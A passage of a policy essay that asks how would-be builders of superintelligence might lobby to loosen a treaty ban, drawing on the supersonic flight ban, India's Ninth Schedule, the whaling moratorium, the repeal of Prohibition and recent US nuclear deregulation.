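Actual spending plans give a lower and firmer number. *Fortune* reported in October 2026, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total, roughly $740 billion, is an approximate floor for what large companies will invest when they expect AI to be profitable and the law allows it. The figure is imprecise because some of the money goes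 to warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and some of the AI it supports would stay legal under a ban on superintelligence.

That last point weakens the claim that a banned industry has no revenue. Companies could keep selling AI systems below the limit and spend some of the revenue campaigning to raise it. Start-ups could spend their investors' money. Chipmakers, electricity suppliers and data-centre owners would gain from more training no matter who did it, so they have less reason than the laboratories to fear newcomers.

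States may matter more than any of these. A government that expected military or economic advantage from loosening the ban might have a seat on the amendment body, in which case it would not need to hire a lobbyist.

### Who profits from the ban?

Some groups would make money from keeping the ban. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named the alliance between such groups and a law's moral supporters "bootleggers and Baptists", after the supporters of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers wanted the laws to survive because they shut down legal competitors for a day.

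With superintelligence, safety campaigners would be the Baptists. The obvious bootleggers are professions whose work AI could take over, and Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's theory suggests they would be formidable. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud point out that years of training are also an unrecoverable investment, so workers whose skills are specific to a declining industry should lobby to protect that industry. Some professions, including medicine, also control entry through their own standards, so they can keep what they gain by lobbying. A threatened profession can get results, as Hollywood's screenwriters did in 2023 when they won contractual limits on studios' use of AI after a strike of nearly five months.

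Doctors and programmers defending existing incomes may well lobby harder than a start-up hoping for future income. But their interests only partly overlap with the ban's purpose. AI far weaker than superintelligence could replace many of them, so a ban that permitted such AI would do little to protect their incomes. They might lobby instead for rules about who may practise medicine or write scripts, and leave others to defend the training limit.

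Companies that sold permitted AI would be less predictable. The ban would protect them from rivals with much better products, so they would probably oppose a general repeal. But they would also be among the best placed to seek an exemption for themselves.

### A ban on fast aircraft

The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land shows how would-be builders behave. No AI enforces it and the danger is only noise, but nobody was selling the banned product when companies set out to change the rule.

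An aircraft that flies faster than sound creates shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a loud crack called a sonic boom. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran test flights in the 1960s and 1970s that provoked a strong public backlash, according to *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), its proposal to replace its ban on civil supersonic flight. The FAA imposed the ban in 1973 because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom. It said then that it aimed to protect people from booms, not to prevent speed as such, and that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. Companies could apply for special authorisations to run tests in isolated areas, but the FAA had issued only four by June 2026.

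One went to Boom Supersonic, an American start-up developing an airliner for 64 to 80 passengers. According to FLYING Magazine's *ICAO Advances International Supersonic Flight Standards*, Boom aims to certify it by 2030 and helped shape new international noise standards. On February 10, 2025, Boom demonstrated a technique called Mach cutoff with its test aircraft. The pilot keeps to a speed and altitude at which the atmosphere bends the shock waves upwards before they reach the ground. This leaves a low rumble, which NASA compared to background street noise.

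On June 6, 2025, less than four months later, President Trump signed an executive order telling the FAA to repeal the ban and set an interim noise standard. The order's deadline for the repeal was December 3, 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The FAA missed it and did not sign a proposed rule until June 30, 2026. The rule would allow supersonic flight if the boom's pressure at the surface stays at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot.

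Congress was working on the same change. The House passed a bill on March 24, 2026, and a Senate committee approved its version on July 22. Public comments on the FAA's proposal closed on August 17. A week later, the FAA eased environmental reviews of test flights, but the ban remained in force and, as Avi-Go (2026) notes, each operator still needed a special authorisation. The FAA does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. Airlines would also need take-off and landing noise standards for the new aircraft, which the FAA has yet to set. The executive order calls for final standards by June 2027.

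### New evidence, lobbying or both?

The case for evidence is fairly good. Boom showed that a private aircraft could do what the FAA had hoped for in 1973, and the proposed limit serves the ban's original purpose. The limit is also strict. NASA's experimental X-59 is designed to produce a softer boom rather than none, and the FAA would continue to bar such flights where the pressure exceeded the limit, because it lacks data on how much boom people will tolerate.

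But evidence alone doesn't easily explain the timing. The FAA took its limit from a 2016 NASA paper and a 1980 study of Concorde's booms. So researchers had measured Mach cutoff nine years before the executive order, yet the ban stayed in place. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to take the lead on supersonic policy, and one result was a simpler application form for test flights. In 2025 the president told the agency what to conclude before it had written its analysis. *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (Daleo, 2026) describes the FAA as under significant pressure from Congress and the White House.

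Industry was closely involved throughout the FAA's rulemaking. In August 2025 the agency held eight listening sessions with six manufacturers and two trade associations, but it heard from the public only after it had drafted the rule. It declined to wait for an international standard on quieter booms, due in 2031, partly because waiting would not "meet the needs of the industry". Its cost summary lists what companies would pay to comply but no costs to people under the flight paths, which is reasonable if the booms don't reach them.

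Boom also had the kind of allies that a firm without an established business needs. AviationPros' *Boom Supersonic-Friendly US Senate Bill Advances to Floor Debate* reports that both senators from North Carolina, where Boom has built a factory, sponsored the Senate bill. The senators from Colorado, where Boom has its headquarters, welcomed the bill partly for the sake of the state's economy, according to *Hickenlooper, Bennet, Colleagues Celebrate Bipartisan Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act Clearing Committee* (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2026). The NBAA, which represents business aviation, also supported the bill. The House bill's sponsor, Troy Nehls, argued that America must not fall behind its "foreign adversaries", according to AVweb's *House Moves to Bring Back Civil Overland Supersonic Flight*.

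Most likely, evidence made the change defensible and politics determined when it came. By Carpenter and Moss's three tests, this is a weak case of capture so far. The industry campaigned and policy moved in its favor, but not clearly against the public interest, because a flight that nobody hears as a boom does not cause the harm the ban was meant to prevent. The final rule could change that assessment. The Competitive Enterprise Institute asks the FAA in *CEI comments on enabling supersonic flight* to go further than it proposed, and operators would choose how to show compliance, subject to the agency's approval.

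The case counts against the idea that firms without sales make weak lobbyists. It fits Stigler's prediction about entry less well, since the proposal is a general standard that any company may meet. The standard does suit the technique that Boom has already demonstrated, and it excludes some quieter-boom designs that might compete with it. But the FAA says it excludes them because of the missing data, and nothing in its account suggests that Boom asked for the exclusion.

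Boom could produce its evidence only because the 1973 rule allowed test flights. Would-be builders of superintelligence would also want permission to test, and they could fairly argue that nobody can prove a system safe without building one. But a failed test could do more harm than the loud noise of a failed supersonic test over a desert, because its effects might not stay inside the test area. Yet an amendment body that refused all tests would prevent builders from making the best argument for loosening the ban, even if that argument were right.

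## Does a demanding amendment rule keep industry influence out?

Boom Supersonic had to persuade one agency, and the president could order that agency to act. An amendment body could be much harder to persuade, because its rules might require a *supermajority*, a set share of the votes above one half, such as three quarters. The AI guardian would keep enforcing the ban until the builders had those votes.

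A demanding amendment rule may not discourage lobbying. Lobbyists care how long a rule will last as well as what it costs to get, and rules last longer when the enforcer is reliable and amendments are hard to pass.

### A reliable enforcer makes a rule worth more

*The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective* (Landes and Posner, 1975) argues that judges with life tenure make lobbying more worthwhile, although they look like an obstacle to lobbyists because nobody can vote them out. Suppose the dairy industry persuades Congress to put a heavy tax on margarine, and a year later the margarine producers offer Congress generous inducements to remove it. Congress is slow to repeal anything, but if judges did whatever the current Congress wanted, they could refuse to enforce the tax, and the dairy industry would have paid for only one year of protection. Independent judges tend to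 enforce a law as the legislature that passed it understood it, so the dairy industry can expect many years of protection and will pay more for it.

How much more depends on the interest rate, *r*, and on the chance, *q*, that judges nullify the law in any given year. If the industry expects the same profit every year, the most it will pay for a law with no end date, as a multiple of what it would pay for one certain year, is

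(1 − *q*)(1 + *r*) ÷ (*q* + *r*)

With an interest rate of 10% and a 20% chance of nullification, the multiple is about 2.9. It ranges from 1.7 to 9 in the examples Landes and Posner calculate, some of which are for laws that last only a few periods. A lasting law would be worth no more than a single period of protection only if the chance of nullification reached 45% to 50% in every period.

An AI guardian that worked as intended would never nullify anything. With *q* at zero and the same interest rate, the multiple rises to 11, so the industry would pay nearly four times what it would if it relied on the judges in the example. So a guardian that nobody can bribe or evade also makes a successful amendment more valuable.

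Reliable enforcement matters most for exclusive licences. If an amendment let three certified laboratories exceed the training limit, the guardian would keep every competitor out more reliably than any court could. Reliable enforcement adds less to the value of a general repeal, which leaves nothing to enforce.

The argument depends on judges honoring old bargains, and the evidence that they do is limited. Landes and Posner counted the acts of Congress that the Supreme Court held unconstitutional between 1789 and 1972 and found 97, about one per two-year Congress. They called the count crude, and it leaves out laws that judges weakened by interpretation.

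### India's Ninth Schedule

What do interest groups do when a strict enforcer refuses them? In India they went over the judges' heads and changed the constitution.

After independence, Indian states passed laws to break up feudal estates and give the land to landless farmers. Landowners sued, and some state courts struck the laws down. The high court in Patna, for example, rejected a law that paid poor owners 20 times the assessed value of their land but rich owners three times. State legislators had promised land reform to an electorate in which most farmers owned no land. The legislators could not amend the constitution, so they lobbied the national parliament. In June 1951, parliament created the Ninth Schedule, a list of laws that courts could no longer strike down for violating fundamental rights.

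The list began with 13 laws, and Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru told Parliament, "We do not wish to add to it." It grew to 282 laws, including 65 that had nothing to do with land reform.

Rajagopalan (2021), in *Interest Groups Repairing Unconstitutionality*, explains the growth by looking at the options of a group that loses in a high court. The group can appeal, seek an amendment or give up, and it picks whichever offers the best return. An amendment was fairly easy to obtain. It required two thirds of the members voting and a majority of all members in each house, but no approval from the states. One amendment could also protect many laws at once, and the amendment of 1976 added 64. For much of this period the governing party had overwhelming majorities in Parliament and members rarely voted against their party, so the two-thirds rule offered little protection.

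Additions to the Schedule fell from about seven laws a year before 1977 to about two a year afterwards, and they stopped in 1995. Rajagopalan attributes this partly to the Supreme Court. In 1973 it ruled, by seven votes to six, that Parliament could not use an amendment to damage the constitution's "basic structure". In 2007 it held that judges could test every law added since the 1973 ruling against that standard, so a group could win an amendment and still lose in court. Other scholars credit the rise of coalition governments, which had fewer votes to spare, but a fragile coalition added 55 laws in 1990. Rajagopalan also notes that Parliament removed the constitutional protection of property in 1978, which explains some of the slowdown because fewer laws then needed the Schedule's protection.

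The Ninth Schedule is good evidence that blocking one route shifts pressure to another. It does not show that small groups beat large ones, because the main lobby was state legislators rather than an industry, and many of the laws took from a few landowners to benefit many voters.

### Who seeks an amendment, and when

Members of Congress have introduced more than 10,000 constitutional amendments, and only 27 have been ratified. In *Rewriting the Constitution*, Boudreaux and Pritchard (1993) tried to predict which groups will seek one. Lobbying for an amendment costs far more than lobbying for an ordinary statute, but an amendment lasts much longer. A group will pay the difference only if it doubts that it could defend a statute later.

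Whether an interest group seeks constitutional protection depends on its *maintenance costs*, meaning what it must spend over time to keep lobbying effectively. A labour union collects dues every year and can defend its gains for decades. The supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, could not charge people for the benefits of living in a more sober country, so free riding made their coalition hard to hold together. A group like that wants constitutional protection while it is still strong enough to get it.

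Safety campaigners look more like the Prohibitionists, and would-be builders with a trade association look more like the union. If so, campaigners will try to write a ban into whichever text is hardest to amend, probably soon after a frightening accident. The builders can lobby every year, so they will look for something easier to change.

Timing matters too. Boudreaux and Pritchard distinguish four situations according to how strong a group's opponents are now and how strong they are likely to become:

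| Opponents now | Opponents later | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | Settles for a statute, since nobody is likely to repeal it |
| Strong | Strong | Probably fails to get an amendment, and may fail to get a statute |
| Weak | Strong | Seeks an amendment before its opponents gain power |
| Strong | Weak | Waits, then gets a statute |

Campaigners who win a ban while the industry is in disgrace should entrench it at once, because their opponents are weak now but will probably recover. The builders face a frightened public that may calm down, so they should play what Boudreaux and Pritchard call a "waiting game".

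However, waiting makes a profit less valuable. At an interest rate of 10%, a profit twenty years away is worth only 15% as much as one today, and a start-up's investors may not stay that long. Large companies and governments are better able to wait. But no one can be sure that fear will fade, and a second accident would put the builders back where they started.

### Blocking minorities

A supermajority rule gives power to whoever wants to keep things as they are. If a change needs *k* votes out of *n*, then a *blocking minority* of *n* − *k* + 1 votes can stop it.

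| Decision, if everyone votes | Votes needed | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a US constitutional amendment in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 34 |
| Ratifying a US constitutional amendment in the states | 38 of 50 | 13 |
| Lifting the international ban on commercial whaling | 67 of 89 | 23 |
| Granting an exemption under the draft superintelligence treaty | 10 of 15 | 6 |
| Raising the training limit under the draft treaty | 8 of 15 | 8 |
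| Changing the articles of the draft treaty | All members | 1 |

A rule that lets a minority block amendments would protect a ban once it was adopted, but an industry can just as easily use the rule to prevent a ban. In 1924 Congress proposed an amendment that would have let it prohibit child labour. Southern cotton manufacturers, who had an advantage over northern competitors because they could employ children, organised a campaign against it. They had help from the National Association of Manufacturers, farm groups and the Catholic Church, which feared interference in its schools. Too few states ratified the amendment to meet the supermajority requirement.

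The same rule could also make a loosening hard to reverse, even if it turned out to be a mistake. Suppose an amendment body of fifteen governments needs three quarters of the votes, or twelve, to change the training limit. If the builders ever get twelve votes, they then need to keep only four governments on their side to block a return to the old limit.

The child labour amendment also shows that a change can take effect without ratification by three quarters of the states. By 1941 the Supreme Court had reinterpreted Congress's power over interstate commerce so broadly that, as Boudreaux and Pritchard note, Congress already had all the authority the amendment would have given it. A ban on superintelligence would have similar weak points wherever someone had to decide what counts as training or how to measure computation.

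Under the draft treaty, a sensible lobbyist would leave the articles alone and work on the training limit.

Requiring a supermajority for limits and definitions as well could help keep industry influence out, but it would also make the limits harder to tighten. The training limit has to fall as algorithms improve, and under a three-quarters rule, four of the fifteen governments could block a reduction. The ban would then in effect loosen every year without the builders having to win a vote.

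### One member at a time, or all at once

Demanding rules work best against a lobby that has to win over each member separately. Suppose lobbying gives each of fifteen members an independent 60% chance of voting to loosen a ban. The middle column below gives the builders' chance of winning.

The last column assumes that events sway all the members together. Half the time, a recession or an arms race raises each member's chance of voting to loosen the ban to 90%. The other half is calm and the chance is 30%, so the average is still 60%.

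| Rule | Members decide independently | Events sway all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (8 votes) | 79% | 52% |
| Two thirds (10 votes) | 40% | 50% |
| Three quarters (12 votes) | 9% | 47% |
| Unanimity (15 votes) | 0.05% | 10% |

If the members decide independently, raising the required vote from a majority to three quarters cuts the builders' chance of loosening the ban from 79% to 9%. If the same events sway all of them, the change barely matters, because nearly all the members vote the same way in a crisis. In that case, even requiring unanimity leaves the builders a one-in-ten chance.

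Real amendment bodies would fall between the two columns. The campaign to end the whaling ban is closer to the middle column because it mostly worked country by country, while the repeal of Prohibition is closer to the last.

### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits for the governments that belong to it. In 1982 it voted to reduce all commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Changing a limit takes three quarters of the votes cast for or against, and a resolution that only states an opinion takes a simple majority. The main votes since then show how far the whaling side has been from what it needs:

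| Year | Question | For | Against | Three quarters of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Set commercial catch limits to zero | 25 | 7 | 24 |
| 2006 | Declare that the moratorium is no longer necessary | 33 | 32 | 49 |
| 2018 | Adopt Japan's plan for a return to commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | 51 |

The moratorium passed with one vote to spare. Its supporters presented it as a pause, and the text called for a review by 1990. The IWC's scientists later developed a cautious method for calculating sustainable catches, and the Commission accepted it in principle in 1994, but the catch limits are still zero. A quarter of the votes is now enough to keep the ban, just as it would have been enough for the whaling countries to block one before 1982.

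Both sides tried to change the result by adding voting members. Conservation groups encouraged countries with no whaling industry to join before the 1982 vote. In the following decades, a number of small Caribbean, Pacific and African states joined and voted with Japan, and many of them received Japanese development aid. Statistical studies have found that countries receiving more of this aid were more likely to vote with Japan. This pattern is consistent with vote-buying but doesn't prove it, because Japan may also give more to governments that already share its views on fishing, and island states have their own reasons to dislike international limits on what they take from the sea.

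Whatever the reason, recruitment got the whaling side its majority. At a 2006 meeting in St Kitts and Nevis, it won the declaration against the moratorium by one vote. The same votes could have reopened commercial whaling if changing catch limits had required only a simple majority, but it required three quarters, which left the whaling side still sixteen votes short. The declaration itself had no legal force.

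They never came as close again. Japan's 2018 plan would have created a committee on sustainable whaling and begun work on relaxing the three-quarters rule. It failed by 41 votes to 27. Japan then left the IWC and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters on July 1, 2019, but ended its Antarctic hunts.

The latest attempt came at Hobart, Tasmania, in the autumn of 2026. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales, with support from Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo. The German campaign group Pro Wildlife saw it as part of an effort to overturn the moratorium, according to *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026* (Kämmerer, 2026). *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that the resolution offered a path back to commercial whaling but that Grenada withdrew it on the last day. The moratorium therefore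 remains in force after forty years.

The conservation side also lost at Hobart. Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay have sought a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic since the late 1990s. Their proposal again fell short of a three-quarters majority, this time by four votes, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026). Finland and Luxembourg, which support the sanctuary, missed the vote.

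The three-quarters rule probably mattered around 2006, when the whalers could have won under a weaker one. By 2018 they didn't have even a simple majority, so something else was protecting the whales. Millions of people cared about them, and well-organised groups spoke for those people at every meeting. Whale meat is also a small business with few customers, even in Japan. Builders of superintelligence could offer much larger inducements to much larger countries, so a three-quarters rule might not stop them.

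The whaling countries also had easier ways to keep hunting than winning a vote. Norway had lodged a formal objection to the moratorium, which exempted it. Iceland left the IWC and rejoined with a reservation. Japan issued itself scientific research permits until it left the IWC. Three countries still hunt whales commercially (Kämmerer, 2026, *Die Internationale Walfangkommission (IWC)*). The French news site Actualités News Environnement puts the number of whales killed since 1986 at more than 45,000 (Jennifer D., 2026, *IWC70 Hobart 2026*).

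An AI guardian would allow none of this. That would have been better for the whales, but it would also have kept Japan in the Commission, with a stronger reason to recruit new members. The moratorium may have survived partly because Japan, the country that most wanted to end it, could leave.

### The repeal of Prohibition

Prohibition had better legal protection than almost any other law in the United States. The Eighteenth Amendment put the ban on alcohol into the Constitution, and any thirteen of the 48 states could block a repeal. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who helped write the amendment, said that repeal was about as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Three years later the states repealed it, and it remains the only amendment ever repealed.

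The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment relied heavily on wealthy donors, including the industrialist Pierre du Pont and the financier John Raskob. Raskob became chairman of the Democratic National Committee in 1928, and the party campaigned for repeal in 1932. Many of these donors hoped that liquor taxes would replace taxes on their incomes.

Boudreaux and Pritchard doubt that these men were the main force. They argue that Congress repealed Prohibition because it needed the money. Federal income tax revenue fell from $2.41 billion in 1930 to $0.75 billion in 1933 because the Depression had destroyed so many incomes. Liquor taxes could replace part of that. They raised $8.7 million in 1932 and $505.5 million in 1936, enough to cover about 30% of the loss. A leader of the repeal campaign in the House admitted in 1934 that without the revenue argument, repeal would have taken at least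 ten more years.

The theory also explains why Prohibition passed in the first place. Before the First World War, liquor taxes and customs duties were the government's two main sources of revenue. Income tax receipts rose more than sixfold between 1917 and 1918. Congress voted for Prohibition in December 1917, two months after passing the law that produced most of that increase, and by then it could afford to lose the liquor taxes.

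Boudreaux and Pritchard's case against the industrialists' influence on repeal is weaker. They point out that income tax receipts rose afterward, from 1.3% of national output in 1933 to 2.4% in 1937, which is the opposite of what the rich backers wanted. But the backers could have done a great deal to bring about repeal and still have been wrong about what Congress would do with the money.

Most Americans wanted repeal by then. When voters in each state elected delegates to decide on it, about 73% of voters chose candidates who favoured repeal. Boudreaux and Pritchard argue that the ban's unpopularity cannot explain why Congress acted, since Congress could have left the ban in place and stopped enforcing it. "No one lobbies to repeal an unenforced law", they write, but Congress could not easily tax liquor sales while they were illegal.

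Landes and Posner conclude that Congress effectively nullified the Prohibition amendment well before its repeal by underfunding enforcement. They note that Prohibition needed a huge effort from police and prosecutors, and that its cases came to dominate the federal courts, but later Congresses would not fund enough police, prosecutors or courts. A law that needs new money every year is worth less to its supporters, because they have to win the argument again with each budget.

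An AI guardian would probably cost little to run once it existed, so a hostile government could not quietly disable it by withholding funds. That would remove the weakness that ruined Prohibition, as well as the compromise in which a ban remains law but everyone ignores it.

Money, public opinion and the Depression probably each contributed to repeal in a different way. Rich donors kept a campaign going through the 1920s, when repeal looked hopeless, so an organisation was ready when opinion turned. Public support then made repeal safe for politicians, and the collapse in tax revenue made it urgent. It is hard to accuse the donors of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standards, because about three quarters of voters also wanted repeal, but the donors did help determine how soon it happened.

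Congress can choose who ratifies an amendment, and to repeal Prohibition it chose specially elected state conventions instead of state legislatures, where supporters of Prohibition were stronger. Ratification still required three quarters of the states, but different people were voting. Congress proposed the amendment in February 1933, and the thirty-sixth state ratified it on December 5, less than ten months later.

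Beer became legal even sooner. The Eighteenth Amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them, and an ordinary statute set the limit at 0.5% alcohol. In March 1933 Congress gave brewers their most valuable exemption by raising the limit for beer to 3.2%, which took only a simple majority. Breweries began selling the beer in April, eight months before the amendment repealing Prohibition was ratified.

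Peltzman's idea that regulators favour producers in a slump fits this history well. It also suggests that the governments on the amendment body might loosen a ban on superintelligence without much lobbying. They would collect taxes from any industry they allowed, and in a deep recession they would all need the money at once. A three-quarters rule could stop a company from buying votes one government at a time, but it would offer much less protection if most of the governments had their own reasons to loosen the ban.

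## What happened when reactor builders sought looser nuclear rules?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can change American nuclear safety rules by a simple majority vote of its five members, whom the president nominates. Even so, until 2024 companies that wanted to build reactors mostly failed to get the safety rules loosened, which suggests that voting rules weren't all that mattered.

### From one agency to two

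The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both promoted civilian reactors and policed their safety. By the early 1970s its critics, including some of its own scientists, complained that it played down doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation, as Camacho explains in *How the NRC lost its independence* (2026). The NRC took over the AEC's safety work the next year, and the promotional work went to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

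An agency with both jobs hardly needs lobbying. An official who hurries a licence through is still doing half of what the law asks.

### Why the United States built so few reactors

For decades after the split, the industry showed few signs of controlling its regulator. The United States has completed only three new reactors in the last 25 years, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica. A captured regulator should have granted licences quickly and allowed plenty of construction.

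One explanation is that the NRC regulated too much. The venture capitalists Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, who have both invested in the nuclear industry, are among the most powerful people who hold this view. A developer may spend years applying for a licence before earning anything, and a new requirement during construction can force it to tear out finished work while loan interest builds up.

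The other explanation is that reactors were a poor investment. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the industry's safety record, points to cheap natural gas and a lack of finance. The dates partly support this. Utilities began cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity stopped growing as fast as they had expected, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led the NRC to tighten its rules. The two newest reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, got their licences in 2012 but opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

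The two explanations are hard to separate because strict rules are one reason reactors cost so much. Regulation probably made a real difference, but slow demand and cheap gas would have stopped many projects anyway. Lyman describes the current loosening as an experiment that will test the over-regulation theory.

The owners of existing reactors seem unlikely to have wanted strict rules to keep out new ones, the motive Stigler's theory would predict. Those owners had to obey most of the same rules, and many of their competitors were gas plants, which the NRC could not keep out.

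So for decades a concentrated interest failed to get the looser rules it wanted. James Q. Wilson's point that regulators fear blame may help explain this. An NRC official would become notorious for approving a reactor that melted down, but would attract little notice for delaying a safe one by three years.

### Japan before Fukushima

Japan had kept something like the AEC's arrangement, with its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the electricity that ran the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

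An independent inquiry set up by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO). It found that the regulators and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. TEPCO did not prepare for such a tsunami, and the regulators did not require it to. The safety agency also told operators that they did not need to plan for long power cuts, then asked the operators to write the justification.

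This case fits Carpenter and Moss's three tests for capture well. Keeping reactors cool through a foreseeable flood is a clear benchmark, and policy fell short of it, saving TEPCO money. The inquiry found that TEPCO had used its close relationship with the regulators to weaken the rules.

The benchmark is easier to set in hindsight, though. Before 2011, TEPCO could say that so large a tsunami was too unlikely to justify the expense, and only a disaster settled the argument. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could not wait for a disaster to prove them right.

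Japan's regulators failed to tighten a safety rule as knowledge of tsunamis improved, and nobody had to repeal one. An amendment body might similarly leave a training limit unchanged while algorithms got better.

### The case for reform

The American reformers have a good case, and people well outside the industry made it too. The NRC designed its rules for large light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant and can each power a city. Many start-ups want to build much smaller reactors in factories. A rule about fence height makes little sense for a reactor buried underground, and a minimum number of operators per reactor becomes expensive when one plant has a cluster of small reactors with modern controls.

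Reactor companies also had more trouble getting permission to experiment than Boom Supersonic, which could make test flights over a desert. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear nonprofit, told ProPublica that licensing and a shortage of sites had made it very difficult to build and test anything in the United States.

Reformers particularly disliked a radiation standard called "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. The law sets a maximum dose, and ALARA requires companies to keep doses as far below it as they reasonably can. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, argues that the standard should weigh the cost of reducing a dose against the benefit, but that in practice people minimise doses whatever the cost. Kathryn Huff, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear office under President Biden, agrees that ALARA is worth reconsidering.

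Too much caution also harms people. If a utility burns coal because it cannot get a reactor approved, people breathe the smoke. Would-be builders of superintelligence could make a similar argument about the diseases it might cure, and an amendment body would have to take that argument seriously.

Environmentalists who wanted carbon-free power joined defence hawks who wanted domestic energy in backing the ADVANCE Act, which the Senate passed 88 to 2 and Biden signed in 2024. The Act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. The new wording repealed no safety requirements, but it gave builders a legal argument that the NRC should count delay as a harm. It also restored a little of the AEC's old concern for the industry's growth.

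The Act fits Carpenter and Moss's tests for capture poorly. The industry wanted it, but so did people with no money at stake, and lawmakers debated it in public.

### Builders reach the White House

The next stage was much less public. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Andreessen helped pick staff for the new administration and Thiel personally vetted at least one candidate for the Energy Department's nuclear office, according to ProPublica. Nuclear start-ups competed for time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. Documents that ProPublica saw show that leaders of many nuclear companies later read drafts of Trump's executive orders on nuclear power and could suggest edits.

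Trump signed the orders on May 23, 2025, with nuclear executives beside him. Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. It also called for staff cuts and 18-month deadlines for reviewing reactor designs. A companion order directed the Energy Department to approve at least three experimental reactors, with the goal of running them by July 4, 2026. Much of the hurry came from a wish to power AI data centres.

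Three weeks later, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had defended the agency's independence. No president had ever fired an NRC commissioner. The White House said organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". In September the two remaining Democrats told a Senate committee that they too could lose their jobs at any time if they disagreed with Trump.

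The staff changed even faster than the commission. ProPublica counted 443 people leaving the NRC and 57 joining between late January 2025 and mid-February 2026. The agency had hired nearly 350 people in Biden's last year. The losses were heaviest in the reactor and materials safety teams and among staff with at least ten years of experience. About a third of those who left took government-wide buyouts, according to Camacho, and the rest resigned or lost their jobs.

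Energy Department officials gained a say in the regulator's work. Seth Cohen, a lawyer five years out of law school with no significant nuclear experience, joined the committee steering the NRC's new rules. He told colleagues to assume the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". He also handed out hats from Valar Atomics, a start-up that wants to build reactors, and the NRC's ethics officials warned him that this probably broke conflict-of-interest rules.

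Valar and two other reactor companies sued the NRC, seeking to remove its authority over their reactors and have states regulate them instead. Before Trump took office, lawyers who followed the case expected the courts to dismiss it quickly, because hardly anyone doubts the NRC's authority. Trump's appointees pushed for a settlement, and the parties were still negotiating in the spring of 2026. A settlement could give the companies part of what they wanted without a judge ruling in their favor.

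Valar did all of this without a working reactor. Like Boom, it had investors and political allies, who seem to have helped it at least as much as sales would have.

### Rules that nobody else could read

The Energy Department has its own safety rules for the experimental reactors in its programme, including those on private sites. Some of these rules are regulations and others are internal "orders". The department must publish proposed changes to regulations and invite comments, but it can change orders without doing either.

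The department rewrote the orders in the autumn and winter of 2025 and gave them to the companies before the public saw them. Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, compared more than a dozen with the old versions. The department had cut over 750 pages, about two thirds of the total. It had replaced seven security directives, totaling more than 500 pages, with one 23-page order. The new versions dropped ALARA and the requirement that one engineer take responsibility for each critical safety system. The old rules prohibited most discharges of radioactive material into public sewers, and the new ones only advise companies to avoid them.

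The experts who reviewed the changes for Brumfiel agreed that the overall effect was looser protection, although a shorter rulebook can be just as safe and old manuals accumulate a lot of unnecessary material. Hanson also doubted that the cuts would speed up reviews, because detailed rules had at least told companies how to comply. The department published the orders about a month after Brumfiel's report.

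The builders had found a part of the system where safety rules could be changed without a vote or public notice. The closest equivalent in the draft superintelligence treaty is the Director-General's emergency power over thresholds.

### The radiation proposal

The NRC could not work in private to the same extent, and its proposals were milder. On July 1, 2026, it released a proposal to remove ALARA from its regulations and a 553-page proposal to overhaul reactor licensing. In *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Patel (2026) called the licensing overhaul possibly the most consequential in a generation.

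ALARA rests on a scientific model in which any dose of radiation is harmful in proportion to its size. Trump's order had attacked that model, but the NRC kept it. Zhang reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (2026) that the agency found no alternative ready for use in regulation. It also kept the basic dose limits of 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for the public (a chest X-ray gives about 0.01 rem). ProPublica had reported a few months earlier that the Energy Department was considering a fivefold increase in the public limit and that the NRC would probably follow.

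Below the limits, companies would no longer have to reduce doses as far as they reasonably could. They could refuse a protective measure because it cost too much, and the NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable threshold. For example, a $100,000 shield that spared each of 20 workers half a rem would prevent a total of 10 person-rem, worth $52,000 at the NRC's figure, so the company could leave it out.

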